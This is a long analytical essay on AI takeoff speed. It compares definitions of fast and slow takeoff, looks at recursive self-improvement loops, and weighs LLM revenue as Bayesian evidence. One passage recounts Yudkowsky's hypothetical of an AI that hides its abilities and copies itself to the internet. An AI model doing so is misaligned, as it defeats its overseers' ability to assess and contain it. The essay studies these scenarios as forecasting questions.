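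The price of any given ability has fallen quickly, which limits how long high initial costs would last. Willison recorded that OpenAI charged $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, a thousand times its price for GPT-4o mini. By May 2025 the newer o3 cost a fifteenth as much as o1-pro. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an industry newsletter, that reasoning models were scoring higher on real software tasks at lower cost. If running costs fell fourfold a year, the rate Ord gives for the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, the $200 copies in the example would cost about $12 after two years.

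The argument for a slower takeoff can survive falling prices, because each new level of ability could still appear first as something expensive and rare, then spread as it got cheaper. This is roughly what Christiano expected. The argument is weaker if AI itself brings the cost down. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that companies might use costly reasoning models to find a new kind of AI that was several orders of magnitude more efficient. A thousand expensive copies might then become a million cheap ones very quickly. Another participant agreed that the first general AI might be short of computing power, but still expected self-improvement to take "months, but not years", which would be abrupt for most purposes.

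Reasoning models could make localized takeoff either less or more likely. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that a smaller model can match a larger one by thinking for longer, which narrows the gap between leading companies and their followers. But the companies with the most chips can also afford the most inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), extra inference sometimes costs as much as a small training run, so the richest companies could apply abilities to important problems that nobody else could afford to use.

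### Reasoning that trains the next model

All of this assumes that companies use most of the extra inference to serve customers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), thought that much of the point of a model like o1 was to generate training data for its successor. When o1 eventually finds a solution, developers can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version, which can then reach similar solutions with less reasoning.

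Ord thought repeating this process might produce something much closer to the old fast-takeoff picture. His precedent was AlphaGo Zero, which improved in a loop:

1. The network suggested promising moves from a quick look at the board.
2. A search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, which made its choices much better and much more expensive.
3. Training taught the network to predict the choices that the search had made.
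4. The improved network guided a new search, and the loop started again.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It kept improving for about 40 days before leveling off. By then the network could play at roughly the level of a human professional without any search. It had absorbed most of the benefit of the compute-heavy reasoning and could use it with little compute.

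If the same loop worked for language models, a company could turn costly abilities into cheap ones in a series of short rounds. The cost of running the thousand copies in the example would no longer be much of a restraint. Ord also warned that the company might do this privately, so that the public saw nothing until it released a much stronger model. He considered the process plausible but not at all certain. It might stop improving early, need years of engineering, or work only in mathematics and programming, where a checker can reject bad solutions. Christiano had proposed a similar loop in 2017 as a way to keep AI safe, because people would supervise each round.

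### Did progress jump after o1?

Measures of overall ability so far show faster improvement, but no takeoff. Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The change came a few months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models may not have caused all of it. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data to September 2026, put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. On this measure, progress roughly doubled in speed and then stayed steady, without the slowdown that Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning might suggest.

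METR also found faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by other organizations put the doubling time closer to four months.

*Redwood Research's trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that a major new training method might produce only a steady trend because long-running trends in AI are the sum of many advances. Several of those advances looked to the people working on them as if they would push progress far above its usual rate, but without them progress would have slowed. On this view, reinforcement learning was one of the advances needed to keep the trend going, as larger networks had been before it.

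This counts against expecting a jump from outcome-based training alone, since companies increased it enormously in about a year while the index, which had sped up in 2024, kept rising at a steady rate. It is weaker evidence against the loop Ord described, because an index based on released models would not show rapid gains inside a company until the company published or released something.

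## Has the meaning of "fast takeoff" changed?

Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" was a definite claim, but many people who now say they expect a fast takeoff have a year or two in mind. This isn't necessarily a retreat, because people measure takeoff from different starting and ending points, and many who use the longer figure never held the shorter one.

### Where "weeks or hours" came from

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements or to explode. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he wrote that only "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" would let it improve at a speed people could follow. Later that month, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he estimated how long a takeoff would take. He thought that any AI that took off would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them wasn't a wide target.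 Chips of the time carried out about two billion steps a second, so that meant less than about six days or more than about 160 years, which he rounded to less than a week or more than a century. He called this a naive version of the argument.

The range from a week to a century looks narrow only beside a much wider one. If a takeoff could last anywhere from an hour to ten thousand years, with each tenfold increase in duration equally likely, that range would cover nearly half the probability. The months developers now take to train a new model are also a reason to favor the middle of the range.

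Readers of *Hard Takeoff* raised similar doubts. One noted that the rate in Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff if he couldn't predict the path quantitatively. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing where it is going. But astronomers can calculate the size of that gap from a theory of orbits.

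Yudkowsky also expected the real FOOM to start late, once an AI understood its own field well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. According to Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, he thought it possible, though less likely, that researchers would first push an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability. His analysis did not seem to allow for an AI that kept improving smoothly from there to somewhat above the smartest people. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* observed that such a late start might give people years or decades of warning.

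### The definitions since

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished three takeoff speeds. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Yudkowsky's "weeks" falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then researchers at Oxford, used only two categories, counting months as fast and years as slow.

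When the research group AI Impacts compared definitions of takeoff, it called the criteria "generally ambiguous". Christiano's 2018 test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. This avoids some of the ambiguity because it leaves out AI ability. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19 percent a year, and in about 23 years if it grows 3 percent a year.

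In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long takeoff would take instead of calling it "fast" or "slow." His model, which Scott Alexander described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, measures takeoff from the point when AI could do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value. Davidson expected AI to be able to do all of them about three years later, and superintelligence to follow in one to twelve months.

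A sample calculation that Alexander quotes shows why that last step is short. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years of work. It also assumes that the easy gains will be gone by the time AI matches people, so the next doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But the computing power that trained such an AI could run 100 million copies of it, which could do that work in about two weeks. The calculation allows about a month. The copies might spend much of that time waiting for chips and experiments, so Davidson's full model includes a penalty for bottlenecks. Alexander found it hard to choose settings that removed the explosion.

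*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two others, starts from an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. In the story, that AI arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a forecasting model in December 2025 that starts from a similar point and estimates how likely each later date is. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote of a "takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D", which ends roughly where Yudkowsky's takeoff begins.

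| Definition | Start | End | Duration | Local? | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that can do AI theory | Far smarter than anything else | Weeks or hours | Yes, one project | AI rewriting itself |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Strong superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Not part of the definition | Growing effort, increasingly from the AI itself |
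| Christiano, 2018 | A four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling | Slow if the four-year doubling finishes first | Not part of the definition | Increasingly useful AI across the economy |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of jobs | Far beyond people at nearly all cognitive work | About 3 years to 100% of jobs, then 1–12 months | No | More investment, and AI doing research |
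| Byrnes, 2023 | Wide knowledge of how general intelligence works | The singularity | Fast if under 2 years | Not part of the definition, but he expects it | A new learning algorithm |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman programmer | Superintelligence | About 9 months | One company, with rivals months behind | Automated AI research |
| AI Futures model, 2025 | AI that can do all of an AI project's coding | Superintelligence | A range of probabilities | Not part of the definition | Automated coding, then automated research judgment |
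| Clark, 2026 | Today's AI research | AI research without people | None stated | No | AI that can do research |

### One history, several verdicts

Suppose AI takes over all AI research in January 2028, superintelligence arrives in January 2029, and world output barely changes before then.

This year-long takeoff isn't fast by Yudkowsky's 2008 standard of weeks. It is moderate in Bostrom's categories, and on the line between months and years in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

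Christiano's test can't classify this takeoff until later, because it depends on world output. Output has not doubled over any four-year period by January 2029, so if superintelligence doubles it during 2029, the takeoff is fast. But factories, laws and cautious customers might slow growth, so that output doubles between 2029 and 2033 and only later doubles within a single year. The takeoff would then count as slow, even though the AI developed in exactly the same way.

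Davidson would date the start of takeoff earlier. If AI could already have done a fifth of all jobs by early 2025, and if fully automated AI research is roughly equivalent to AI that can do any job, the history almost exactly matches his forecast, which he presented as an account of a gradual takeoff. On those assumptions, AI took three years to reach full ability and another year to reach superintelligence. The flat economy doesn't weaken the match, because Davidson measures what AI could do, not what employers use it for.

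For Byrnes the verdict depends on the kind of AI. If a new learning algorithm became widely known at the start of 2028, the world had one year, and the takeoff was fast. If the superintelligence was a scaled-up language model, people had known the basic recipe for many years, and the same events fall outside his two years. (He thinks the second case impossible.)

The history is a little slow by the standard of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in late summer 2027 and superintelligence follows about four months later, so the history's full year is about three times as long. The AI Futures model doesn't divide takeoffs into fast and slow, and its makers would ask only how probable a one-year gap was. By Clark's usage, the takeoff ended in January 2028, before anything superhuman had appeared.

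Kokotajlo's forecast also depended on the definition. He once put the chance of a hard takeoff at 70 percent by his intuitive sense of takeoff speed, and at more like 85 percent by Christiano's test. He argues that short timelines make a fast takeoff on Christiano's test more likely, because weaker systems would have too little time to spread through the economy and double it.

### What drifted

The duration changed most. In the mid-2010s, Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 had proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. Ten years later he co-wrote a scenario in which equivalent progress took most of a year. LessWrong's community encyclopedia entry *AI takeoff* now defines a hard takeoff as taking "minutes, days, or months". Some sources still use the older meaning, such as an AI safety textbook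 from CeSIA, a French research center, which describes a fast takeoff as lasting days or even hours.

The meaning of "slow" changed even more. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff took decades or centuries. Christiano thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would be years rather than months or decades, and Davidson's supposedly gradual takeoff finishes in about four years. A fast takeoff of a year or two is much closer to a slow one of four years than hours were to decades.

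The project expected to produce a fast takeoff also grew. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted the claim that one machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go within weeks from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to easily taking over the world. The leading company in *AI 2027* is a giant with enormous data centers, and its closest competitor is only months behind. By 2026 several firms had made self-improvement their business plan. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. The startup Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and another, Discovery Loop, planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.

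Today's forecasters picture thousands of AI agents that write software, run experiments and train their successors, rather than a lone program. Yudkowsky had moved part of the way toward this picture by 2021. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published conversation between the two, he sketched an AI that DeepMind uses on a dozen internal experiments. Its successor rebuilds itself, and the staff give it ten times the computing power while they debate whether to tell an outsider. A later version hides its abilities and copies itself to the internet. He offered this only as a counterexample to Christiano, and warned readers not to treat it as his central forecast.

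Some of the changes follow from how AI developed. One reason Bostrom gave for a sudden gain was that a human-level AI could read the whole internet very quickly. A member of the reading group asked why an AI that could read that fast wouldn't have read most of it before reaching human level. Language models did read most of it before then, so reading the internet can no longer cause a sudden gain at human level.

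Parts of the original idea have survived. Every definition in the table except Byrnes's and Christiano's makes AI's contribution to its own development central, and most still end with AI far beyond human ability. Proponents also still expect the outside world to lag behind. Axios distinguished a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories from its wider effects. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected a lag because he thought regulators and habits absorb most of the effect of new technology. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic.

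### Complaints about the words

Raymond Arnold, one of the people who run LessWrong, objected that "slow takeoff" is a misleading name for what may be the faster route to powerful AI. Alexander makes the same argument in his post on Davidson. If weak AI speeds up research a little, and better AI speeds it up more, the world gets powerful AI sooner than if nothing happened until one great insight. On a graph, the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point.

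That is true if both curves reach the top on the same date, but Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't. He called it "disingenuous" to say that slow takeoff means AI matters sooner, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further away. On his graph, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top after it. The disagreement is about whether an abrupt insight might come early, and changing the terms wouldn't settle that. But Arnold is right that a newcomer who hears "slow" will probably imagine having plenty of time.

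The glossary *What are the differences between a singularity* tries to fix the problem by adding terms that distinguish fast from slow takeoff and continuous from discontinuous takeoff. In its terms, Christiano expects a continuous takeoff that eventually becomes very fast.

"Explosive" can also mean different things. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord separates growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date from growth that merely keeps accelerating. Suppose AI ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. The total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings follow, so ability becomes infinite by then. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4), and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite. Forethought's analysis found that the first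 pattern is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Larsen went further than Arnold and listed takeoff speed among widely used ideas he considers bad. He finds the concept unclear and Christiano's four-year test arbitrary, and sees no reason to consider worlds that pass the test separately from worlds that fail it. He also thinks people make unstated assumptions when they use the concept, for example that in a slow takeoff the public will have woken up to AI or that alignment will be much easier. He would rather say how far apart two milestones are, such as automating all coding, automating all AI research, or multiplying the Earth's energy output by a thousand.

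One reader agreed that the names are bad but defended the distinction between smooth and sharp progress. The reader wrote that this distinction has been a main source of disagreement about AI safety for about ten years, and that using dates for milestones instead would replace an argument about how AI works with shallow forecasting. The history above supports both views. Its dates are more informative than "fast" or "moderate" would be. But the two dates would be the same whether AI had improved evenly throughout 2028 or hardly at all until a jump in December, and developers would have had months of warning in the first case and almost none in the second.

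It may also be hard to say when takeoff starts. In another discussion, a commenter argued that takeoff used to mean the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, but that AI had instead become better than most people at some things while staying worse at others. The commenter thought takeoff had already begun. Someone else replied that the world was clearly not yet transformed in the way Christiano described, so Christiano would call a takeoff fast if it began now and finished within a few years.

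### Retreat or refinement?

Yudkowsky has not quietly retreated from "weeks or hours" to "a year or two". In 2021 he estimated that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in about a month, which is close to his original range. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his position as a few hours to a few years, but the longer range mostly reflects the choice of where to start measuring. He had also said during the original debate that his argument would survive a two-year FOOM, so he did not stretch the definition after ChatGPT to allow for two years.

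Yudkowsky changed his view of the setting, giving up much of his confidence in small teams and modest hardware. Even before language models, he had left open whether to expect a "local" FOOM in one project or a "global" one across the economy. His 2013 paper calling for research on returns to intelligence lists this as a separate question.

Most of the longer durations come from people who joined the debate later. Byrnes has been fairly consistent since 2023, with an upper limit of about two years, although he has sometimes measured from the new algorithm's first impressive results instead of from the point when many people know how it works. Kokotajlo and Larsen built their forecasts around automated research at large companies. None of them had previously forecast a takeoff of weeks. The same goes for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, who joined Clark, OpenAI's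 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion.

Alexander did change his usage, and said so. He presented his account of Davidson's model as penance for having called such a takeoff "slow", because he had come to think that a process lasting a few years deserved a more alarming word.

The case for a real refinement is therefore stronger for individuals than for the community as a whole. Bostrom's "moderate" category and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which included months, also allowed for longer takeoffs before modern chatbots existed. But someone who reads "fast takeoff" today can easily credit a 2008 prediction with support for a much milder one. One longtime participant complained that newcomers don't realize how fast a takeoff people used to mean. The confusion can also make a theory harder to refute.

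The difference matters for safety because a company could study several generations of models in a year, but not in an afternoon. People may still waste the year, as Byrnes expects, or find that they can't solve alignment in that time. Those claims, about institutions and the difficulty of alignment, need separate evidence.

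## How much should years of gradual progress lower the odds of abrupt takeoff?

Years of gradual progress count against an abrupt takeoff only if they were less likely on that view than on its rivals. The likelihood ratio, which Christiano also used to score the Olympiad bet, measures how much less likely. If an observation was certain given a gradual takeoff and had a 50 percent chance given an abrupt one, the ratio is 2. Someone who thought an abrupt takeoff 80 percent likely, or 4 to 1, would divide those odds by 2 to get 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, and a ratio of 4 is two bits.

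It is hard to judge how likely the events of the last few years were under each view. Christiano and Byrnes argued about this on LessWrong in 2023, using language model revenue as their test case.

### Does fast takeoff predict anything about revenue?

In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, his page of brief notes, Christiano wrote that most people who worry about AI safety agree that economic growth will eventually become explosive, but disagree about how much AI will affect the world before then. He suggested measuring this by how much general AI systems earn in a year. On the gradual view, they will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, so the automation of the whole economy will look like the continuation of a trend. On the fast view they will earn less, but its proponents had not said how much less. Christiano filled in a range for them, from $10 million a year,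 roughly the scale of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of the gradual view.

He spread the probability evenly over the six tenfold steps in that range (a log-uniform distribution), so takeoff was equally likely to begin in any of them. Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps into the range. The fast view therefore gave a one-in-three chance that takeoff would have begun by then. It hadn't, so the odds should move toward the gradual view by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps would have passed and the factor would be 3.

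Christiano complained that proponents of fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky in particular, did not acknowledge gradual progress as evidence against their view. He admitted that the test was lopsided, since no similar evidence could favor a fast takeoff before it happened. He compared the two sides to Alice, who expects the world to end on a fixed date, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment up to that date. Bob's view becomes a little less likely each day the world doesn't end.

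One commenter agreed with the factor of about 1.5, but pointed out that it also favored people who think general AI is impossible. The commenter also described Yudkowsky's view differently, though this doesn't change the arithmetic. Christiano understood the view to be that weak AI systems have little effect, while the commenter thought Yudkowsky expected early systems to earn more and more, but takeoff to come before they had time to transform anything.

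Byrnes objected to the whole procedure. He does not regard LLMs as an early form of the AI that will take off, so his belief in fast takeoff doesn't help him predict how much revenue LLMs will earn. The law of conservation of energy, he wrote, doesn't give the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be unfair to treat the law as a very vague guess about the half-life and penalize it for that. A physicist who needed the half-life would use other knowledge. Byrnes would likewise forecast LLM revenue from what the systems can do and how big their markets are.

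Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is partly a claim about the world in which powerful AI arrives. If LLMs transform that world first, the takeoff is gradual, and he would care much less about whatever Byrnes calls AGI. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that earlier AI won't have such a large effect, and must believe that its revenue will stop growing at some level. Christiano allowed that Byrnes might put the limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case all the evidence would arrive in the step from one to the other. But he asked why, in principle, revenue could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

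Byrnes answered "Fair enough!" He expects that AI won't matter as much as farming or industry did until it differs importantly from today's LLMs. He suggested that LLMs might become as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then level off. He also gave two reasons for caring whether takeoff is gradual: people might see small failures that resemble the later catastrophic ones, and the world might change so much that today's plans would no longer fit it. He thought LLMs could become as important as the internet without either happening.

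The tritium analogy fails at one point, because conservation of energy holds whatever the half-life is, while Byrnes's fast takeoff requires the effects of LLMs to stay under some limit. Christiano was right to insist on this requirement. But Byrnes's limit is so high that the first billion dollars gave almost no evidence about whether LLMs would stay under it.

### How much are two bits worth?

Christiano thought the evidence went beyond the revenue figure, because LLMs were automating real mental work and revenue and investment were growing very quickly. He considered these developments practically certain if big deep learning systems were going to transform the world and perhaps 25 percent likely if they weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 4. He said his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25 percent to 50 percent.

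He called this an update of "about a factor of 2", but his odds rose by a factor of 3, from 1 to 3 to even. A full factor of 4 would have taken him to 57 percent. More importantly, his hypothesis was about deep learning, not the speed of takeoff. Someone who expects a scaled-up LLM to take off abruptly could accept all of these numbers and expect the takeoff sooner.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky. They said his theory divides thinking into a weak kind, which can be useful but never becomes general, and a strong kind, which can become general. Revenue isn't part of that theory, so someone who holds it would change their mind only if an LLM's output had features they thought required the strong kind. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had become less sure how much money the weak kind could make but had no reason to give up the division. They broadly accepted Christiano's figures but asked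 why two bits should bother anyone, since Yudkowsky could truthfully say that he had updated by two bits and still considered fast takeoff the leading hypothesis.

Two bits of evidence against fast takeoff would lower someone's confidence in it from 80 percent to 50 percent. Someone who started at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, would fall only to a little under 5 to 1, or 83 percent. The commenter was therefore right about the arithmetic, but only because Yudkowsky started out so confident. The commenter had some sympathy with the complaint that Yudkowsky was overconfident.

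Christiano answered that in messy subjects, a factor of two is about as much evidence as people normally get for one realistic view over another. Ten such factors take someone from 99.9 percent to about 50, so a couple of them every few years are too important to ignore. He added that Yudkowsky treated a factor of two as important when it favored his view, and had been condescending about people who gave only a 50 percent chance to a covid response as inept as the real one. Christiano also asked for a description of the tasks that the weak kind of thinking couldn't do.

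### What language models have earned since

In 2023 Christiano thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner, but it grew faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Axios later put it at about $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

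The two 2026 figures total about $135 billion a year, but nobody has audited them. Both are run rates, which project a recent short period over a whole year, and the Anthropic figure comes from a single source. OpenAI's is especially uncertain because *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) had reported a little over $40 billion only six weeks earlier. Revenue also depends on accounting, as Christiano warned, because work that one company buys from another counts, while the same work done in-house doesn't. None of this matters much on a scale of tenfold steps, since the total is still about $105 billion with the lower OpenAI figure.

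Christiano's range can again serve as an illustration. At $1 billion a year, four of the six steps remained, and at $100 billion two remain. That growth halves the odds of a fast takeoff relative to a view that fully expected the growth. Someone who gave a fast takeoff an 80 percent chance in 2023 should now be at 67 percent, and someone at 95 percent should be at 90.

The bottom of the range makes no difference to this result. Byrnes reasonably objected that everyone always knew AI could earn $1 billion a year without a takeoff. But if the range starts there instead of at $10 million, two of its four steps are now gone, and the odds still halve. The top matters more. Christiano was willing to raise it to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, which would lower the odds by 40 percent instead of 50.

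Under the original range, the next tenfold increase would lower the odds by a larger fraction than any before it. Going from $100 billion to $1 trillion would halve them, whereas the first step, from $10 million to $100 million, reduced them by only a sixth.

The growth surprised some cautious forecasters too. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil says he once thought the leading companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year after ten years, but by then expected this in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reportedly passed $30 billion a year by the summer of 2026.

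There are also more than two hypotheses. A skeptic in the discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* noted that the revenue so far also fits an investment bubble, or narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to AGI soon, and said professional investors mostly hold one of those two views. If someone gives 40 percent to a fast takeoff, 40 to a gradual one and 20 to no takeoff from this technology, and thinks the revenue was equally likely under the last two, then halving the odds of fast takeoff leaves 25, 50 and 25. The skeptical view gains in the same proportion as the gradual one.

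### Which fast takeoff?

Christiano's range treats fast takeoff as one hypothesis, but its proponents hold several, and these gave LLM revenue very different chances.

Someone who believed all of Yudkowsky's 2008 view, including that a small team with modest hardware would start the takeoff, should have been surprised to see companies with giant data centers sell a hundred billion dollars of AI a year before takeoff. His view didn't rule this out, since it allowed for years of ordinary work first.

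Others expect a threshold when AI research is automated. One commenter in the 2023 discussion explained that, on this view, the effect of AI before the threshold depends on how long people have to adapt it to particular jobs. AI would earn little before the threshold if it comes soon, but could earn a great deal if it comes late. Christiano's log-uniform range is a fair summary of that uncertainty.

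Byrnes puts the limit on LLMs at about the scale of the internet, so the revenue so far was likely under his view and is almost no evidence against it. His view should still lose a little probability, because the abilities of LLMs surprised him.

The table shows how someone's beliefs would change if they started with an 80 percent probability of abrupt takeoff, divided among the three versions. The starting shares and chances are invented for illustration.

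| Hypothesis | Share at $1 billion a year | Chance that AI earns $100 billion a year before takeoff | Share at $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 package | 40% | 1 in 10 | 8% |
| Threshold at automated AI research | 30% | 1 in 2 | 31% |
| Byrnes's new kind of AI | 10% | Nearly certain | 20% |
| Gradual takeoff | 20% | Nearly certain | 41% |

This person's total for abrupt takeoff falls from 80 percent to 59, and almost all of the loss comes from the 2008 package. The threshold version keeps its share because it predicted the evidence about as well as the hypotheses did on average. Byrnes's version doubles, although it made no successful prediction that the gradual view didn't also make. Defenders of abrupt takeoff now talk less about basements and more about automated research or a different learning algorithm, which isn't suspicious in itself, because somebody reasoning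 correctly would have moved the same way. It would be suspicious if they had given a version its 10 percent starting share only after the revenue arrived, because that share should reflect how plausible the version was beforehand.

The threshold version depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and revenue is also a poor measure of that. A company could earn a trillion dollars from customer service without coming any closer to the threshold. If AI did a growing share of the research for several more years without runaway progress, that would be stronger evidence against this version than revenue is.

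The main test of Byrnes's version is still to come. If LLM revenue tripled every year from $135 billion, it would pass $10 trillion in about four years, which is about the earliest Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to appear. Either revenue growth slows greatly, or LLMs will have transformed the economy before his algorithm arrives, which by Christiano's argument would be a gradual takeoff. Byrnes expects the slowdown, so he is making a prediction about revenue, but for the early 2030s rather than 2023.

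### Evidence that pulls the other way

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles within one. By this test, fast progress in AI can be evidence for a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should double during 2029, after already doubling between 2025 and 2028, and should probably be starting to accelerate. He saw no sign of that acceleration.

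If powerful AI will arrive soon and takeoff will be gradual, the economy should already have sped up. Anyone who accepts that it hasn't must lower their confidence in either early arrival or gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo wrote that Christiano and the researcher Ajeya Cotra mostly gave up on early dates, whereas he mostly gave up on gradual takeoff. LLMs have since improved quickly enough to make early dates more plausible, and world output has not visibly responded. By this argument, the same years that made Yudkowsky's package of views look worse have made a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense more likely.

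Christiano himself has moved in this direction. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent in 2018, then raised it to between 40 and 50 percent in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. That change multiplies the odds by between 1.6 and 2.3, about the same factor by which growth from $1 billion to $100 billion lowers them in his revenue argument.

But he now put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between his two categories. He gave less than 10 percent to the abrupt jumps he called "teleportation", and that figure was falling. He was becoming more confident that takeoff would be fast by his definition and less confident that it would look like the one Yudkowsky described.

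A simple model he gave there shows how both can be true. Suppose AI does the same work as people, so total output is the sum of the two, and human output is 100. If AI output triples every year, it goes from about 1 to 100 in four years. Total output rises from 101 to 200, and ordinary human growth makes up the rest of a doubling. The next year, AI output rises to 300 and total output to 400, so the economy's first one-year doubling comes right after its four-year doubling.

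If AI output quadruples every year instead, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 50 to 200, taking total output from 150 to 300. The economy grew by only about half in the four years before that, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew at the same rate every year.

Christiano thought at the time that AI revenue was probably growing somewhat faster than threefold a year. OpenAI's reported figures since then would also put its growth above that rate, though growth at this stage can't settle much. If revenue of $135 billion tripled every year, it would take about six more years to match a world economy of roughly $100 trillion.

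He expected several things to make takeoff slower than in the model. People and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, which would raise economic output earlier. He thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would keep people useful enough, for long enough, to make takeoff clearly slow. Companies also can't build computers as fast as they can copy software, and investment can't keep multiplying forever. One reader thought the gains from combining people and AI were small enough to ignore.

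On the other hand, Christiano noted that companies might use a large share of their AI for AI research, where few people work. Progress there could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

He thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it transforms the world. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff by his test is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends on how accountants value speculative investment in AI. Reported revenue in 2026 is still in the lower range.

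The same figures have persuaded some people that Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued that anyone shown a modern coding agent in 2021, and told that every business could buy it cheaply, would have been amazed at how little the economy had changed. The writer counted this in Yudkowsky's favor, because life may look normal for most people until it changes suddenly. A commenter replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 percent of American output and growing at least threefold a year. The commenter thought Christiano had expected revenue to pass $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. That now looked unlikely, but revenue above $1 trillion by then looked likely. On a logarithmic scale, this is still closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's.

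The writer identified a real weakness in Christiano's case. Since 2021, AI's abilities have grown faster than its effect on economic output, so at any given level of ability the world looks more normal than Christiano had led people to expect. But a commenter on an earlier version of this argument pointed out that AI's small economic effect favors a gradual takeoff with few economic consequences over one with many, and doesn't favor a sudden jump in ability.

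Another reason Kokotajlo discounts the economic figures is that he thinks people could lose their chance to prevent a disaster before world output accelerates at all. He would rather watch for early warning accidents and for AI tools that can help with alignment. If he is right, a takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's test even if researchers had studied every generation of AI before it.

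## Are the reinterpretations unfalsifiable?

Each explanation that fast-takeoff proponents have given for the gradual progress of language models lets them keep expecting disaster. Their critics suspect that they would have kept expecting it whatever had happened. If so, their view is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it, and scientists usually treat that as a reason to ignore a claim.

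### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

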